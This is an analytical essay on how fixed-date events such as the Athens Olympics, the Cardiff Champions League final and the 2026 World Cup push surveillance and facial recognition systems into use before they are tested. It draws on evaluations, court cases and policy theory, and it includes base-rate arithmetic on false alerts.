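# How elections, summits, sporting events and crises speed the deployment of immature AI

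## Why a fixed date can push an untested system into use

Some AI systems go into use before anyone has shown that they work, because an election, a summit, a sporting event or an emergency leaves no time to test them. The pattern is older than today's AI. In late July 2004, less than three weeks before the Athens Olympics opened, Greek officials were still running field tests on a 255-million-euro surveillance network, according to China Daily's *Athens tests new security system after transport drill* (2004). Greece formally accepted the system in December 2008, more than four years after the Games, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Greece fully accepts SAIC upgrade of Greek C4I security command system* (2008).

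A *one-off event* is an election, summit, sporting event, product launch or emergency that nobody can postpone or repeat to suit a test schedule. *Premature deployment* means putting a system into real use before evidence from realistic conditions shows that it does its job without unacceptable harm or expense. This depends on what people knew at the time, so deploying a system that turns out to work was still premature if nobody had checked it first. A *relaxed review* is a legal exception, shortened test, waived approval or lighter procurement rule that the authorities grant because of the event. Relaxed reviews often lead to premature deployment, but running late can also cause it, as seems to have happened with the Athens project.

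### From deadline to deployment

Most basically, a fixed date takes away the option to wait. After long haggling, Greece awarded the Athens contract in March 2003, only seventeen months before the opening ceremony, to a consortium under Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC), an American defence contractor. In April 2004, a report carried by the security news site OODA Loop (2004) quoted a senior government source who said the police would not have time to learn the system. The source compared it to "putting a peasant who only knows how to drive a tractor" at the wheel of a limousine, and thought the network should have been in place a year earlier. In an ordinary project the buyer would have postponed the launch, but Greece had to use whatever it had on 13 August or do without.

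Accounts differ on whether the integrated command system for the 2004 Athens Olympics worked in time. *In the Shadow of the Spectacle* (Molnar, 2013), a dissertation on Olympic security, says that it did not and that the authorities fell back on conventional policing, with 70,000 soldiers to help. A senior vice president of SAIC, the contractor, insisted that the network had been fully operational during the Games and complained that Greece had paid less than half of the price (Associated Press, *U.S.-Led Security Group Says Still Awaiting Full Payment*). The system at first fell short of the customer's requirements, and the revisions and extra work cost SAIC $124 million in losses, according to Defense Daily's *Greece Accepts SAIC C4I System Developed for 2004 Olympics*. An international arbitrator later ordered Greece to pay the company more than $52 million over a breach of contract (Washington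 Technology, *Greece to dish out $52M to SAIC to settle breach of contract*, 2013). Neither the losses nor the award establishes how well the cameras and software performed in August 2004.

Officials are also more likely to be blamed for leaving an available tool unused before a bombing than for buying a useless one when nothing happens. Hosts must promise stringent security to get a big sporting event, and Fussey and Klauser, in *Securitisation and the mega-event*, describe them as constantly at risk of catastrophic damage to their reputation if they fall short. Hutchins and Andrejevic (2021), in *Olympian Surveillance*, write that a security failure at an Olympics can become an indictment of the whole host country's competence. Budgets are at least consistent with that fear. Giulianotti and Klauser (2010), in *Security Governance and Sport Mega-events*, give security costs of about $180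 million for Sydney in 2000 and $1.5 billion for Athens, the first Summer Games after the attacks of September 11.

Still, this argument infers motives from incentives, and budgets alone cannot show what officials were thinking when they signed the contracts. It also depends on an assumption about how great the danger is. *Rethinking security* criticizes most scholarship on Olympic security for assuming that the Games are exceptional and therefore at higher risk than normal, an assumption it says even critics of the surveillance industry share. If the risk really is far above normal, an official who chooses an untested tool may be making a sound bet; otherwise, fear of blame is the better explanation.

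Governments then adjust law and procurement to meet the date. For the 2006 football World Cup, Germany temporarily privatised public spaces where fans would gather, which let hired companies watch those spaces more intensively than the law would have allowed the police to, according to Giulianotti and Klauser. France instead openly legalised algorithmic video surveillance before the 2024 Paris Olympics. This software flags set events on camera, such as a dense crowd, without identifying anyone. *Algorithmic Olympics* (Zatsepina and Ludvigsen, 2025) highlights the fight over the legalisation and the technology's inaccuracies. Lawmakers can attach a sunset clause, which makes a permission expire on a set date unless they renew it. Without one, an exception can remain in law for years. Queensland banned assemblies of more than three people ahead of the 1982 Commonwealth Games and did not fully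 repeal the law until 1991.

An event also lets the vendor show its product to other potential buyers. While SAIC was providing security for the Athens Games, one of its executives listed possible uses for the same equipment in American homeland security, and US Border Patrol officials were considering similar systems, according to Nextgov's *SAIC watches over Olympics* (2004). Another man in the same article said the Olympics are not where "you want to test out new technology". SAIC had signed for a fixed $302 million, so it bore much of the cost when the system needed more work.

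That contract also required SAIC to leave a working system behind for the Greek state. This is the last step, in which the tool stays in use after the event. Greece had bought the Athens cameras to stop a terrorist attack during the seventeen days of the Games, but many stayed up afterward. Molnar, drawing partly on Samatas's *Security and Surveillance in the Athens 2004 Olympics* (2007), writes that they were later used for routine traffic monitoring and to watch political protests during the economic crisis.

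### A bet with invented numbers

Is it foolish to switch on an untested system? That depends on the alternatives, and a small invented example shows how much a deadline changes them. Suppose a system works with probability 0.4. If it works, the gain is 10, and if it fails, the cost is 4, in whatever units one likes. Deployed untested, it is worth

0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 4 = 1.6.

Now suppose the buyer can run a reliable test and deploys the system only if it passes. The buyer then has a 40% chance of gaining 10 and otherwise loses nothing from failure, so testing first is worth 0.4 × 10 = 4, minus the cost of the test. This is the better plan if the test costs less than 2.4, which is the expected loss from failure that it avoids.

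A fixed date changes the choice if the test would end after the event. The result would then come too late to protect anything, so testing first is worth 0, or less once the cost of the test is counted. Deploying untested is still worth 1.6, so a sensible official deploys. With these stakes, the bet remains favourable until the chance of success drops below 4 in 14, or about 29 percent, so a deadline can make it reasonable to switch on a system that will probably fail.

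A test that finishes just before a deadline may be little more useful than one that finishes after it. The Athens field tests came eighteen days before the opening ceremony. Tests that late let engineers fix small faults, but if even a terrible result would not have stopped the system from being switched on, the tests played no part in deciding whether to use it.

Things look different once the tool stays on. Suppose that a system which doesn't work goes on generating wasted patrols and misplaced trust after the event, so that failure costs 8 where it used to cost 4. Untested deployment is then worth

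0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 8 = −0.8,

and the buyer would be better off with nothing. The example is harsh in one respect, because it lets the costs run on after the event while the gains stop. A tool that works on ordinary days would keep earning too, and if both figures double, the bet is worth 3.2. Which version is closer to the truth depends on whether the tool has a real job once the crowds go home. And after the event there is finally time to test. A buyer who deploys for the event, tests afterwards and removes the system if it fails gets the original bet, worth 1.6, and avoids most of the later losses. The trouble starts when the system stays and the test never happens.

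This gets worse when officials are blamed more for doing nothing than for deploying a bad tool. Suppose the tool is worth −0.8, and an official expects criticism for doing nothing that would be as bad for them as a loss of 1. Even if the official feels the public's loss in full, deploying looks better, because −0.8 is greater than −1. If the public bears most of that loss, as it usually will, deploying looks better by a much wider margin.

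### Why rare targets produce mostly false alerts

Systems at big events tend to look for very rare things, and this misleads buyers who have seen only a demonstration. Live facial recognition, for example, compares faces on camera with a watchlist as people pass. Suppose 100,000 people walk by, 10 of whom are wanted, and the software catches 9 of the 10 but wrongly matches one in every 1,000 of the others. Even with that low error rate, it produces about 100 false alerts and 9 true ones, because 99,990 of the people are not wanted.

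Two percentages describe this result, and people often confuse them. The *false positive rate*, the fraction of harmless people who trigger an alert, is 0.1 percent. The *false alert share*, the fraction of alerts that are wrong, is 100 out of 109, or about 92 percent. A salesperson will naturally quote the first, but an officer who has to approach someone and ask for identification needs the second. The false alert share was also above 90 percent at the 2017 Champions League final in Cardiff.

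The share of alerts that are false depends on the crowd as much as on the software. In a demonstration with 1,000 volunteers who are on the watchlist and 1,000 who are not, the same program gives 900 true alerts and 1 false one. To produce as few false alerts as true ones in the big crowd, it could make only about one false match per 11,000 people, an eleventh of its current rate. A test in a room full of volunteers, even an honest one, is therefore weak evidence of how the program will perform in a stadium, which is why the definition of premature deployment specifies realistic conditions.

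A system with a high share of false alerts can still be worth using. If a check takes an officer ten seconds and missing a real threat could lead to deaths, a hundred wasted checks may be acceptable. But someone has to work out how much each check burdens the police and the person they stop, and whether staff who see eleven wrong alerts for each right one will still be paying attention when the right one comes. A trial can measure both, but a deadline often leaves no time for one.

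### Ratchets, windows and legacies

Social scientists worked out much of the theory long before it was applied to AI. The *ratchet effect* describes how government powers and programmes expand quickly in a crisis and shrink only partly when it ends. Robert Higgs (2009), in *The Political Economy of Crisis Opportunism*, attributes it to opportunists inside and outside the state, who use an emergency to get new agencies, laws and policies through. Some of the agencies and laws outlast the emergency, and some of the court decisions remain as precedents. Most importantly, in Higgs's view, the crisis changes people's ideas about what a government may do. Econlib's *Government Growth* gives the example of New York City's rent controls, which date from the Second World War.

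The ratchet effect is easy to overstate. Much of the wartime expansion of government later reversed. A government that is bigger after a war than before it may have been growing anyway, so the ratchet is real only if the government ends up bigger than its old rate of growth would have made it. Economists have pressed Higgs on this point, treating emergencies as temporary departures from a long-run trend that has deeper causes. In the Independent Institute's *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect*, Higgs answers that they are measuring the wrong thing. He argues that spending can fall back while the government's scope and power do not, and that part of what remains is people, such as the Americans who went home from war service with new contacts and a liking for power.

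That complaint about measurement is fair, and it also applies to surveillance, where the number of cameras may matter less than who is allowed to use them and for what. It also makes the theory very hard to refute, because a sceptic can't easily rule out a legacy that, in Higgs's words, "no econometrician can tease out" of the statistics.

The political scientist John Kingdon's 1984 idea of a *policy window* helps explain why a particular tool gets adopted in the first place, which the ratchet explains less well than why tools stay in use. Kingdon pictured policymaking as three separate streams of problems, policies and politics. A window, in the summary by DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, is an often fleeting chance to join them. Cairney (2018), in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, stresses that the solution has to come before the problem. A major proposal takes years or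 decades to develop, while policymakers' attention shifts abruptly from one issue to the next, so it is too late to start from scratch when a window opens. Successful advocates therefore "lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand", in Kingdon's words as quoted in Power to Persuade's *Tips for policy success*. A surveillance company before an Olympics fits this description well, with the added advantage of knowing the date years ahead.

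A policy window favours proposals that look ready. In Kingdon's theory, advocates need a proposal that could work as intended and that enough people will accept, and before an event a good demonstration can substitute for evidence that it would work. The theory therefore gives a reason to expect hosts to adopt tools that are already available, but not to expect those tools to work. Cairney also complains that most scholars use the window metaphor superficially, which is easy to do because one can describe any adopted tool afterwards as having found its window.

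Molnar describes three proposals for surveillance cameras in Vancouver, which hosted the 2010 Winter Olympics. In 1996 the city's police asked for 16 cameras in a poor district with a serious drug problem, but public opposition defeated the plan. In 2006 they proposed cameras for an entertainment district, citing the coming Olympics among their reasons, and that plan also failed. In early 2009 the city's emergency managers recommended that the council accept about 2.5 million Canadian dollars from the province and the federal police for movable cameras, and the city had 84 cameras for the Games. The prospect of an Olympics was therefore not enough on its own. The cameras seem to have also needed outside money, and perhaps a design that looked less permanent.

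Researchers who study sport use the term *security legacy*, which Giulianotti and Klauser define as the security strategies and effects that continue to matter after an event ends. The most obvious of the six kinds they list is new surveillance technology, such as the extensive camera network Beijing kept after the 2008 Olympics. The others are policing practices, laws, the clearing of unwanted groups from an area, changed relations between residents and police, and redevelopment with a security purpose.

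Fussey and Klauser point out, however, that these events leave uneven legacies. New technologies were used throughout security at the 1994 World Cup, the 2002 Winter Olympics and Athens, but were less widespread in London in 2012, where the armed forces also moved their equipment elsewhere after the Games. In Vancouver the federal police rented 900 cameras for Olympic sites, and the contractor later removed them all. In Molnar's account, the city's own smaller system remained, along with a new policy for it. The policy presented the cameras as a non-invasive aid to public safety. Officials believed this put the cameras outside provincial privacy rules, but operators still sometimes used them to watch particular targets. The result, a permission for surveillance that outlasted most of the equipment, is close to what Higgs had in mind.

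All the major British football grounds had closed-circuit cameras by the early 1990s, and the technology then spread to most big town centres after what Giulianotti and Klauser call a successful pilot. Football could probably serve as a pilot partly because matches are held regularly. An operator who gets something wrong one Saturday can try something else the next, while an Olympic host has no similar chance to try again.

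### Was the technology coming anyway?

A rival explanation is that these systems would have been deployed anyway. Cameras got cheaper, software got better, police forces wanted both, and plenty of cities without any event bought them too. On this view, an Olympics or an emergency makes the deployment more visible and, at most, brings it forward a little.

The Vancouver record gives some support to both explanations. The proposals of 1996 and 2006 show that the police wanted cameras long before the Olympic money arrived, as the rival explanation would predict, and private contractors had been supplying movable cameras for big events in the city since 2002. The funding was also only partly for the Games, since roughly a fifth of it came from a provincial programme to study cameras in high-crime areas. But both earlier proposals failed, and without the Olympics the cameras might have been installed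 much later or not at all.

One way to test whether an event led a city to adopt a tool is to compare the host with similar places that had no event, such as cities that bid for the same Games and lost. Counting cameras in the host city before and after isn't enough, because the number would be expected to rise even if the city had been going to install them anyway. If the host adopts a tool first and the other cities catch up within a few years, the event only sped up adoption, whereas a lasting gap means it had a longer-term effect. Records from before the event also help. A budget line or signed order that predates the winning bid is evidence that the city would have adopted the tool anyway, and a run of refusals followed by a sudden approval is evidence against that. Emergencies are harder to study this way, since a pandemic leaves few unaffected places for comparison.

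Even if every one of these tools would have arrived within a few years anyway, the event could still have caused *premature* deployment, because it can affect how well a city tests a system as well as when the city buys it. Without the event, the same city might have bought the same software three years later and tried it out for six months first. Testing this explanation requires comparing the trials, approvals and contract terms for the event with those the same buyer applied to similar purchases in ordinary years. The case for blaming the date is strong if an authority skipped a step it normally takes and gave the event as its reason. The date explains very little if the authority's ordinary purchases also go untested.

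## Facial recognition at sporting events, from Tampa in 2001 to the 2026 World Cup

Police first tried facial recognition on a big sporting crowd in Tampa, Florida, in January 2001, and police forces have kept using it at matches and carnivals since. Few event technologies have such a long public record. A university team followed the police in Cardiff for ten months, and British judges have ruled on the cameras three times. In some of these places the police were clearly rushing to meet the date of a match, while in others they had no deadline.

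### From a face in the crowd to an arrest

Live facial recognition starts with a watchlist, a set of photographs of people the police want to find. The software measures the distances between facial features in each photograph and turns them into numbers called a template. It does the same with every face a camera detects, then compares the new template with those on the watchlist and scores how similar they are. In the system South Wales Police bought in 2017, the score runs from 0 to 1, as Davies, Innes and Dawson explain in *An Evaluation of South Wales Police's Use of Automated Facial Recognition* (2018). When a score passes a chosen threshold, the software alerts an operator, who decides whether the two pictures show the same person. If the operator thinks they do, nearby officers stop the person, check their identity and perhaps make an arrest.

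The supplier, the Japanese company NEC, suggested a threshold of 0.55, but the police could change it. A higher threshold produces fewer false alerts but misses more wanted people. A claim that such a system is "90 percent accurate" therefore means little without the threshold the police used. NEC told operators to rely on their own judgement rather than the score. That was sensible, because they saw only the score from when a person first came into view, even if it would have risen as the person walked closer. Some people, known in the field as "lambs", resemble many others and can set off false alerts repeatedly.

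Police also use this kind of software to try to identify unknown suspects from still pictures, such as security camera images. The software compares each picture with stored custody photographs, of which South Wales Police had about 450,000. Because the search isn't live, the operator can take time over a ranked list of up to 200 candidates.

### Tampa's free trial

On 28 January 2001, cameras at Raymond James Stadium in Tampa captured the faces of people arriving for the Super Bowl, and software compared them with the files of the local police, the FBI and other agencies. The spectators did not know about it, and the companies involved announced it in a press release after the game. According to a news report preserved on the Politech mailing list, the game was the first major sporting event to use face matching, and the system's designers expected interest from the 2002 Winter Olympics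 and from European football leagues with a hooligan problem.

The software produced 19 possible matches among 71,000 spectators, and the police arrested nobody, as Hutchins and Andrejevic recount. Police said afterwards that the 19 people had outstanding warrants, according to Vice's *That Time the Super Bowl Secretly Used Facial Recognition Software on Fans*. Without arrests, it is hard to see how anyone could be sure that the people in the photographs were in the stadium, though they may well have had warrants. An officer who was there later admitted that the crowd and the architecture "proved overwhelming". The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) complained that fans had gone through a "computerized police lineup" as a condition of admission, and asked who had authorised it.

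The same officer still persuaded the council to approve a one-year trial in Ybor City, an entertainment district, using software that its maker, Visionics, supplied free. A different company, Graphco Technologies, had provided the surveillance at the stadium, so the Super Bowl had not tested the product that Tampa later installed. The police began scanning faces on Seventh Avenue on 29 June 2001, according to the ACLU's *Drawing a Blank*. This was more than two months before the September 11 attacks, so fear of terrorism after those attacks can't explain the decision.

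The police in Ybor City had no deadline either, so they could have spent months testing the cameras on volunteers before looking for real suspects. The Super Bowl seems to have contributed an enthusiastic officer and some publicity, and the other reason for the deployment was the system's low price.

The system logs, which the ACLU obtained under Florida's open-records law, show that the software never identified anyone in the police database. The department stopped actively using it in August 2001, about two months after starting, according to the ACLU's *Poor Performance of Tampa's Face-Recognition Technology* (2002). By May 2002 the software had produced many false alerts and no arrests, but police officials planned to recommend it to the council, as Security Sales & Integration reported in *Ybor City Surveillance Cameras Yielding No Arrests* (2002). The city extended the trial to two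 years.

Tampa police stopped using the software in August 2003. "It didn't work," a spokesman, Captain Bob Guidara, said in the Los Angeles Times' *One Last City Is Scanning for Faces in the Crowd*. The department's press release claimed that the software had "proved reliable in testing", according to Nextgov's *Tampa drops face software* (2003). If so, the tests did not predict how it would perform on a busy street. Nobody could say exactly what had gone wrong, because the police did not know how many wanted people had walked past the cameras. Boston's Logan Airport had run a more informative trial in 2002, in which volunteers whose pictures were in the database played terrorists. Two systems spotted them 153 times and missed them 96 times, a success rate of about 61 percent.

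Tampa could at least drop the software easily, because the police had an annual agreement with the supplier and declined to renew it. The 36 cameras stayed up, as Krause reported in *Fla. Police Eliminate Controversial Facial-Recognition System*, but the city had installed them a few years before it got the software, so they were not a legacy of the Super Bowl.

By 2010 the Tampa police were using facial recognition again, on photographs officers took of drivers at traffic stops. They compared these with 7.5 million mug shots and had arrested more than 500 people, according to the IAPP's *This week in privacy history* (2010). A driver at the roadside is easier to identify than a fan in a moving crowd. The police had found a better use for the technology than the one first advertised, though the arrests do not show how many of these people they would have caught without it.

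### Cardiff and its 2,470 alerts

South Wales Police became the first British force to use facial recognition at a large sporting event on 3 June 2017, when Real Madrid played Juventus in football's Champions League final in Cardiff. The force had a fair reason to want help from software, because British officers would not know the faces of foreign troublemakers. It built its application for £1.95 million from the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, around the coming match, and committed £600,000 of its own money.

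The Home Office awarded the money in January 2017, less than five months before the final. In that time the force had to choose a supplier, fit out four vans and train its staff, and the training began only in May. It ran two test deployments before the week of the final. For the match it loaded about 1,200 photographs and sorted them into colour-coded lists, from red for people who seemed a serious risk to green for people whose presence was only of interest. A blue list held pictures of police officers. The force knew when its officers were near a camera, so it could check whether the software recognised them, which Tampa's police had apparently not thought of doing.

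The force had expected about 170,000 fans, but more than 310,000 people were in the city that day. The software produced 2,470 alerts, and 2,297 of them were wrong, according to BBC News' *2,000 wrongly matched with possible criminals at Champions League*. That is 93 percent, although press reports usually gave the figure as 92.

The force blamed poor photographs from other agencies, including UEFA, European football's governing body, according to press reports quoted by Best Practice AI. Its chief constable, Matt Jukes, said that officers "did not take action" on the false alerts and had arrested nobody wrongly. A spokesman added that no member of the public had complained, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. The lack of complaints is less reassuring, since people whose faces set off an alert on an operator's screen will normally never hear about it. Still, the operators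 were there to throw out bad matches and largely did so, which kept most of the 2,297 false alerts from leading to wrongful stops.

Bad photographs can't have been the only problem. The Home Office had required an independent evaluation as a condition of the grant, so Davies and colleagues at Cardiff University observed the police at work from the final until March 2018. After they delivered an interim report, NEC offered the force a new algorithm. The evaluators counted each algorithm's results separately for the events where they had complete data.

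| | First algorithm, including the final | New algorithm, from October 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 2,710 | 146 |
| Operator judged the match correct | 94 | 38 |
| Operator judged the match wrong | 1,962 | 72 |
| Outcome unknown | 654 | 36 |
| Arrests | 4 | 14 |

The police made one arrest for roughly every 680 alerts with the first algorithm and about one for every ten with the new one. The share of correct alerts rose from 3 percent at the final to 46 percent at the Six Nations rugby matches the following year. Davies and colleagues credit both the new software and operators who had learned to adjust it.

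The evaluation counted a match as a "true positive" if an operator believed it, though the operator could have been wrong. The force also reported 173 correct alerts at the final alone, while the evaluators found only 144 across all the events. On either count, fewer than one in ten alerts at the final were correct.

More seriously, a high share of correct alerts does not measure how many wanted people the software missed. The blue list could have helped measure this, but the police recorded its matches so badly after the final that the evaluators had to leave them out. In a small field trial, the software recognised about 76 percent of the people it was looking for, a figure the evaluators call very rudimentary.

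NEC had promised in its brochure that the software was "proven to work in the real world" and could cope with crowds and poor light. In Cardiff the system froze, lagged and crashed when people filled the frame, and it struggled as daylight faded. The force switched the cameras on too early by the definition of premature deployment, and the date of the final is the obvious reason. But early deployment of this kind can pay off, because somebody was measuring the results and the supplier then improved the product. Without the final, there might have been no money for the cameras and therefore no evaluation.

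The evaluators did not publish their full report until September 2018, more than fifteen months after the match. Until then, as the Centre for Crime and Justice Studies complained in *Facial recognition software, more accurate, but fair?*, the police had used the technology at large gatherings without robust evidence that it was useful.

As in Tampa, the slower searches of custody photographs seem to have been more productive than live cameras. Live cameras led to 18 arrests over about 55 hours in the deployments that the evaluators counted, while the photograph searches had led to more than 100 charges by April 2018. A charge comes later than an arrest and is harder to secure, so the comparison probably understates the gap, although the police also ran more than 2,000 photograph searches.

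### The Bridges case

Within seven months of the final, the police were using a system they had bought with a football crowd in mind on an ordinary shopping street. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, was near the cameras in Cardiff city centre on 21 December 2017, and again at a defence exhibition the following March. He was not on a watchlist, but he argued that the cameras must have recorded his face, and the police did not dispute it.

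By April 2019 the force had used live facial recognition on about 50 occasions and may have scanned half a million faces. Bridges claimed that this violated his right to privacy under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. A public body can interfere with that right only if it acts "in accordance with the law" and in proportion to its purpose. In September 2019 the Divisional Court rejected his claim entirely. He appealed on five grounds, and in August 2020 the Court of Appeal upheld three of them in *The Queen (on the application of Edward Bridges) v The Chief Constable* (2020).

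The appeal judges found that the police had too much discretion. No clear guidance limited whom officers could put on a watchlist or where they could use the cameras, so the interference with people's Article 8 rights was not in accordance with the law. The judges also faulted the force's data protection assessment, because the force had wrongly assumed that the cameras did not infringe those rights.

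Bridges's last successful ground of appeal concerned testing the software for bias. British public bodies have a duty to consider whether their policies might discriminate. The lower court had excused the force because, when it began its trial of the software in April 2017, nobody had suggested that the software might treat women or ethnic minorities differently. The Court of Appeal saw no clear evidence that the software was biased, but held that the force had broken the law by not taking reasonable steps to find out. Later evidence that the software was unbiased would not have cured the breach.

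But the ruling let police keep using live facial recognition if they wrote tighter rules and looked for bias, which is why Deka Chambers' *Judgment in Bridges* (2020) called the result a "narrow victory". Bridges lost on proportionality because the court thought the potential benefits were great and the effect on him minor. The court counted anticipated benefits as well as actual ones, so a police force could win on this point without first proving that its system worked. He also lost on a technical point about a policy document required under an Act that had not yet come into force on the two days in question.

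In April 2023, almost six years after the final, South Wales Police announced that it would bring back its cameras. It had by then done the checking that the judges wanted, through further trials and an independent evaluation. According to the force, the evaluation found no problem with bias. ITV News' *South Wales Police to bring back facial recognition cameras* (2023) reported that people in Cardiff were split on the idea.

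### British police and the law in 2026

London's Metropolitan Police won a similar case in the High Court in April 2026, *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police*. Officers had stopped Shaun Thompson, a community worker, near London Bridge in February 2024 because the software matched him with a photograph of his brother, who was on a watchlist. When he declined to give fingerprints, they threatened to arrest him. Human checks are of limited use against such mistakes, because brothers who look alike can fool an operator as well as the software. Fussey, Davies and Innes also argue in *'Assisted' Facial Recognition and the Reinvention of Suspicion and Discretion* that officers' discretion and the technology shape each other.

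Thompson and Silkie Carlo, who runs the campaign group Big Brother Watch, argued that the force's 2024 policy still left officers too much discretion, but the court disagreed. The policy allows London police to use live facial recognition at crime hotspots, when they have specific intelligence about a wanted person, and in protective security operations, which include major events. Senior officers must authorise each use and weigh its effect on people's rights.

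The claimants did not challenge that part of the policy, or ask whether the cameras were proportionate. *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* (Page, 2026) argues that this narrow framing left significant questions unanswered. The judges also refused to admit expert reports on the cameras' reach and effectiveness, because neither bore on whether the policy was lawful. The ruling is therefore not evidence that the cameras work. The claimants planned to appeal, according to *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition* (Starkey, 2026).

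The available evidence of results comes from the government, an enthusiastic supporter of the technology. In the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), ministers credit fixed cameras in Croydon, in south London, with 173 arrests in about six months. They add that crime there fell by 10.5 percent from the previous year, but without a comparison with similar areas, nobody can tell how much the cameras contributed. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, police used facial recognition to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested 7 of them for breaching their conditions. The Home Office gave no count of false alerts for either place, so these figures can't be compared with Cardiff's. The software has surely improved. Hutchins and Andrejevic cite American government tests from 2018 in which most algorithms outperformed those of five years earlier, and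 the Home Office says that independent testers have checked the algorithm in its new vans.

Those vans are part of an £11 million programme to triple the number available to forces in England and Wales. Legislation is moving more slowly. Ministers consulted the public between December 2025 and February 2026, and in November they promised a statutory framework in the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026). They want independent tests for bias and a watchdog that could ask a court to stop a force from using the technology. Officers would be able to use facial recognition only when they believed wanted people might be in the area.

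William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, oversees police use of both technologies. He welcomed the plan but listed many gaps. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he asked who would decide whether a given technology was effective and noted that practice still differed between forces. In mid-November, more than nine years after the Cardiff final, the government had yet to put the bill before Parliament. The Home Office was already considering a new use for live facial recognition, enforcing immigration law at transport hubs and public events, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Home Office Plans Facial Recognition Rollout To Target Unlawful Re-Entry* (2026).

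Football clubs have been slower than the police to adopt facial recognition. It is not widely used in the Premier League, according to Privacy International's *Moving Goalposts*. The league's clubs fill large stadiums most weeks of the season, which suggests that big matches do not inevitably lead to face scanning.

### The 2026 World Cup

The United States hosted 78 of the 104 matches at the 2026 men's World Cup, in eleven cities, and Canada and Mexico hosted the rest. The American organisers had serious reasons for heavy security, since they expected more than five million foreign visitors over 38 days and feared terrorist attacks and hostile drones. The White House task force in charge called its job a "zero-fail" mission, according to the Associated Press' *Andrew Giuliani-led task force readies for 'zero-fail' World Cup mission* (2026). Officials who describe their job that way will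 find it hard to turn down a security tool, whether or not it works.

Much of the money came from the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which in May 2026 put its spending on the host cities at nearly $900 million (FEMA, 2026). The largest part was a $625 million grant programme to protect venues, train staff and pay for more police and emergency cover. Another $221 million was for defence against drones, according to Ranking Digital Rights' *No Fair Play* (2026), a critical survey of the tournament's surveillance. By June the federal total had passed $1 billion, according to The Conversation's *World Cup Propels Surveillance To New Heights* (2026).

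The rules of the $625 million programme gave FEMA until 30 January 2026 to announce awards, and the grant period ended on 31 August. A city that ordered new equipment only after the announcement could have had little more than four months to install and test it before the opening match in June.

The cities' purchases are hard to trace. Ranking Digital Rights found that only Atlanta, Boston and Dallas had disclosed any of their plans for the FEMA money. Atlanta's police expanded their drone unit, and Dallas's police spent part of the money on more cameras. Massachusetts paid for cybersecurity, drone detection and tools that give commanders live intelligence. Houston's council approved $350,000 for cameras that use AI to detect vehicles and pedestrians along a road between the fan events and the stadium. According to The Conversation, Seattle's mayor switched on and expanded a camera network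 that the city had shut down over privacy concerns. None of these is a system that searches a crowd for wanted faces.

Several stadiums used facial recognition, mostly to admit fans. WIRED's *Soccer Fans, You're Being Watched* reports that Boston's stadium let registered fans enter and buy food with their faces, and that Miami and Atlanta had similar technology. This is a much easier task than a watchlist search. The fans have supplied a photograph and want to be recognised, so they look at the camera. Nearly all of them are in the database, so most matches will be right, and a fan the software fails to recognise can show a ticket instead. Good results at the entrance are therefore no reason to trust the same software with a watchlist.

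Entry by face is voluntary, but critics doubt how free the choice is. Ranking Digital Rights points out that fans who refused typically faced slower queues, in a summer of record heat. Critics also worry about privacy because FIFA, the sport's world governing body, set no fixed limit on how long it would keep its hospitality customers' personal information. The tournament isn't solely responsible for these systems, though, as Atlanta's stadium had been admitting fans by face since a pilot in 2022.

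There is less evidence of live watchlist searches at the matches. The Conversation's article, by the privacy lawyer Anne Toomey McKenna, describes stadium cameras that can analyse the faces of people in and around the grounds, but it does not show that they ran such searches. Ranking Digital Rights found that police in host cities use Clearview AI, an online database for identifying faces, but found no contract specific to the World Cup. Secret use is still possible. *A city's push for facial recognition on public buses ignites debate* (McMurray, 2026) recounts how New Orleans police relied on a private company's live facial recognition cameras despite a city ordinance against the technology.

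The clearest plan for a watchlist at the 2026 World Cup was in Kansas City, but the system was not deployed in time. The transport authority wanted to use cameras on nine buses to look for missing persons, banned riders and people on a police list. The supplier, SafeSpace Global, had worked in nursing homes, prisons and schools but never on public transport. Officials halted the project shortly before its launch in the spring, partly because the buses needed better Wi-Fi routers and partly because Missouri, uneasy about facial recognition, withheld money they had counted on. They planned instead to send up to 40 more officers to patrol stops and transit centres.

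"We're kind of going old school," said Tyler Means of the transport authority. Paying for more police had been an option for the city all along. Missouri's doubts, along with the routers, held up the system as a formal review normally would. Ryana Parks-Shaw, a member of the city council, was glad of the extra time and wanted officials to "do it right".

The project continued after the deadline passed, and Means expected to launch later in 2026 with as many as 30 buses, more than three times the original number. That fits the view that the city wanted the cameras anyway and the World Cup only provided an occasion. SafeSpace Global's chief executive said it would take three or four months to configure the software once the money arrived, so there was now time for a proper trial. But the authority's stated aims for its two-year pilot were to cut security costs, improve response times and "address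 societal challenges", which are so vague that it would be difficult for the pilot to fail.

FIFA required every host city to publish a human rights plan, and its guidance suggested that the plans cover surveillance and AI. It first set the deadline for March 2025, then moved it to August. By the beginning of April 2026, only four of the sixteen cities had published anything, according to Ranking Digital Rights. The kick-off date stayed the same, so the time to object to the plans shrank from more than a year to a few weeks.

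Of the American cities, only Boston dealt explicitly with privacy. In the summary of its plan, Atlanta promised a review of facial recognition and a public report on surveillance, but the full document contained neither commitment. Boston also bans its government from using facial recognition, but such a ban does not stop a private stadium from offering it to fans.

Critics' main fear is that the equipment will stay and be used on new targets. Clara Lilley of the campaign group Privacy International told WIRED that organisers use major sporting events to "normalize biometric surveillance in everyday life". McKenna, who has advised police on drones, accepts that security matters but says that in her experience surveillance systems are rarely removed once installed. Some of the plans support her point. The government of the State of Mexico, for example, has confirmed that it will keep a platform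 that draws on 5,000 new AI cameras.

Vancouver kept its movable cameras after the 2010 Winter Olympics, but for the 2026 World Cup it promised to switch on its new cameras only for the event and take them out of service afterwards. No other host city's plan set a clear time limit. Vancouver also sent privacy assessments of the cameras to the provincial regulator. Its promise to retire the cameras is easy to check, but Ranking Digital Rights is sceptical because past hosts have seldom kept such promises.

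The American cities gave outsiders much less information to check. In New York, three committees of the bar association asked the organisers to evaluate the tournament's effects on human rights afterwards, including whether the city had kept the commitments in its plan. It is unclear whether any American host city has since published such an evaluation, or a count of how often its cameras were right.

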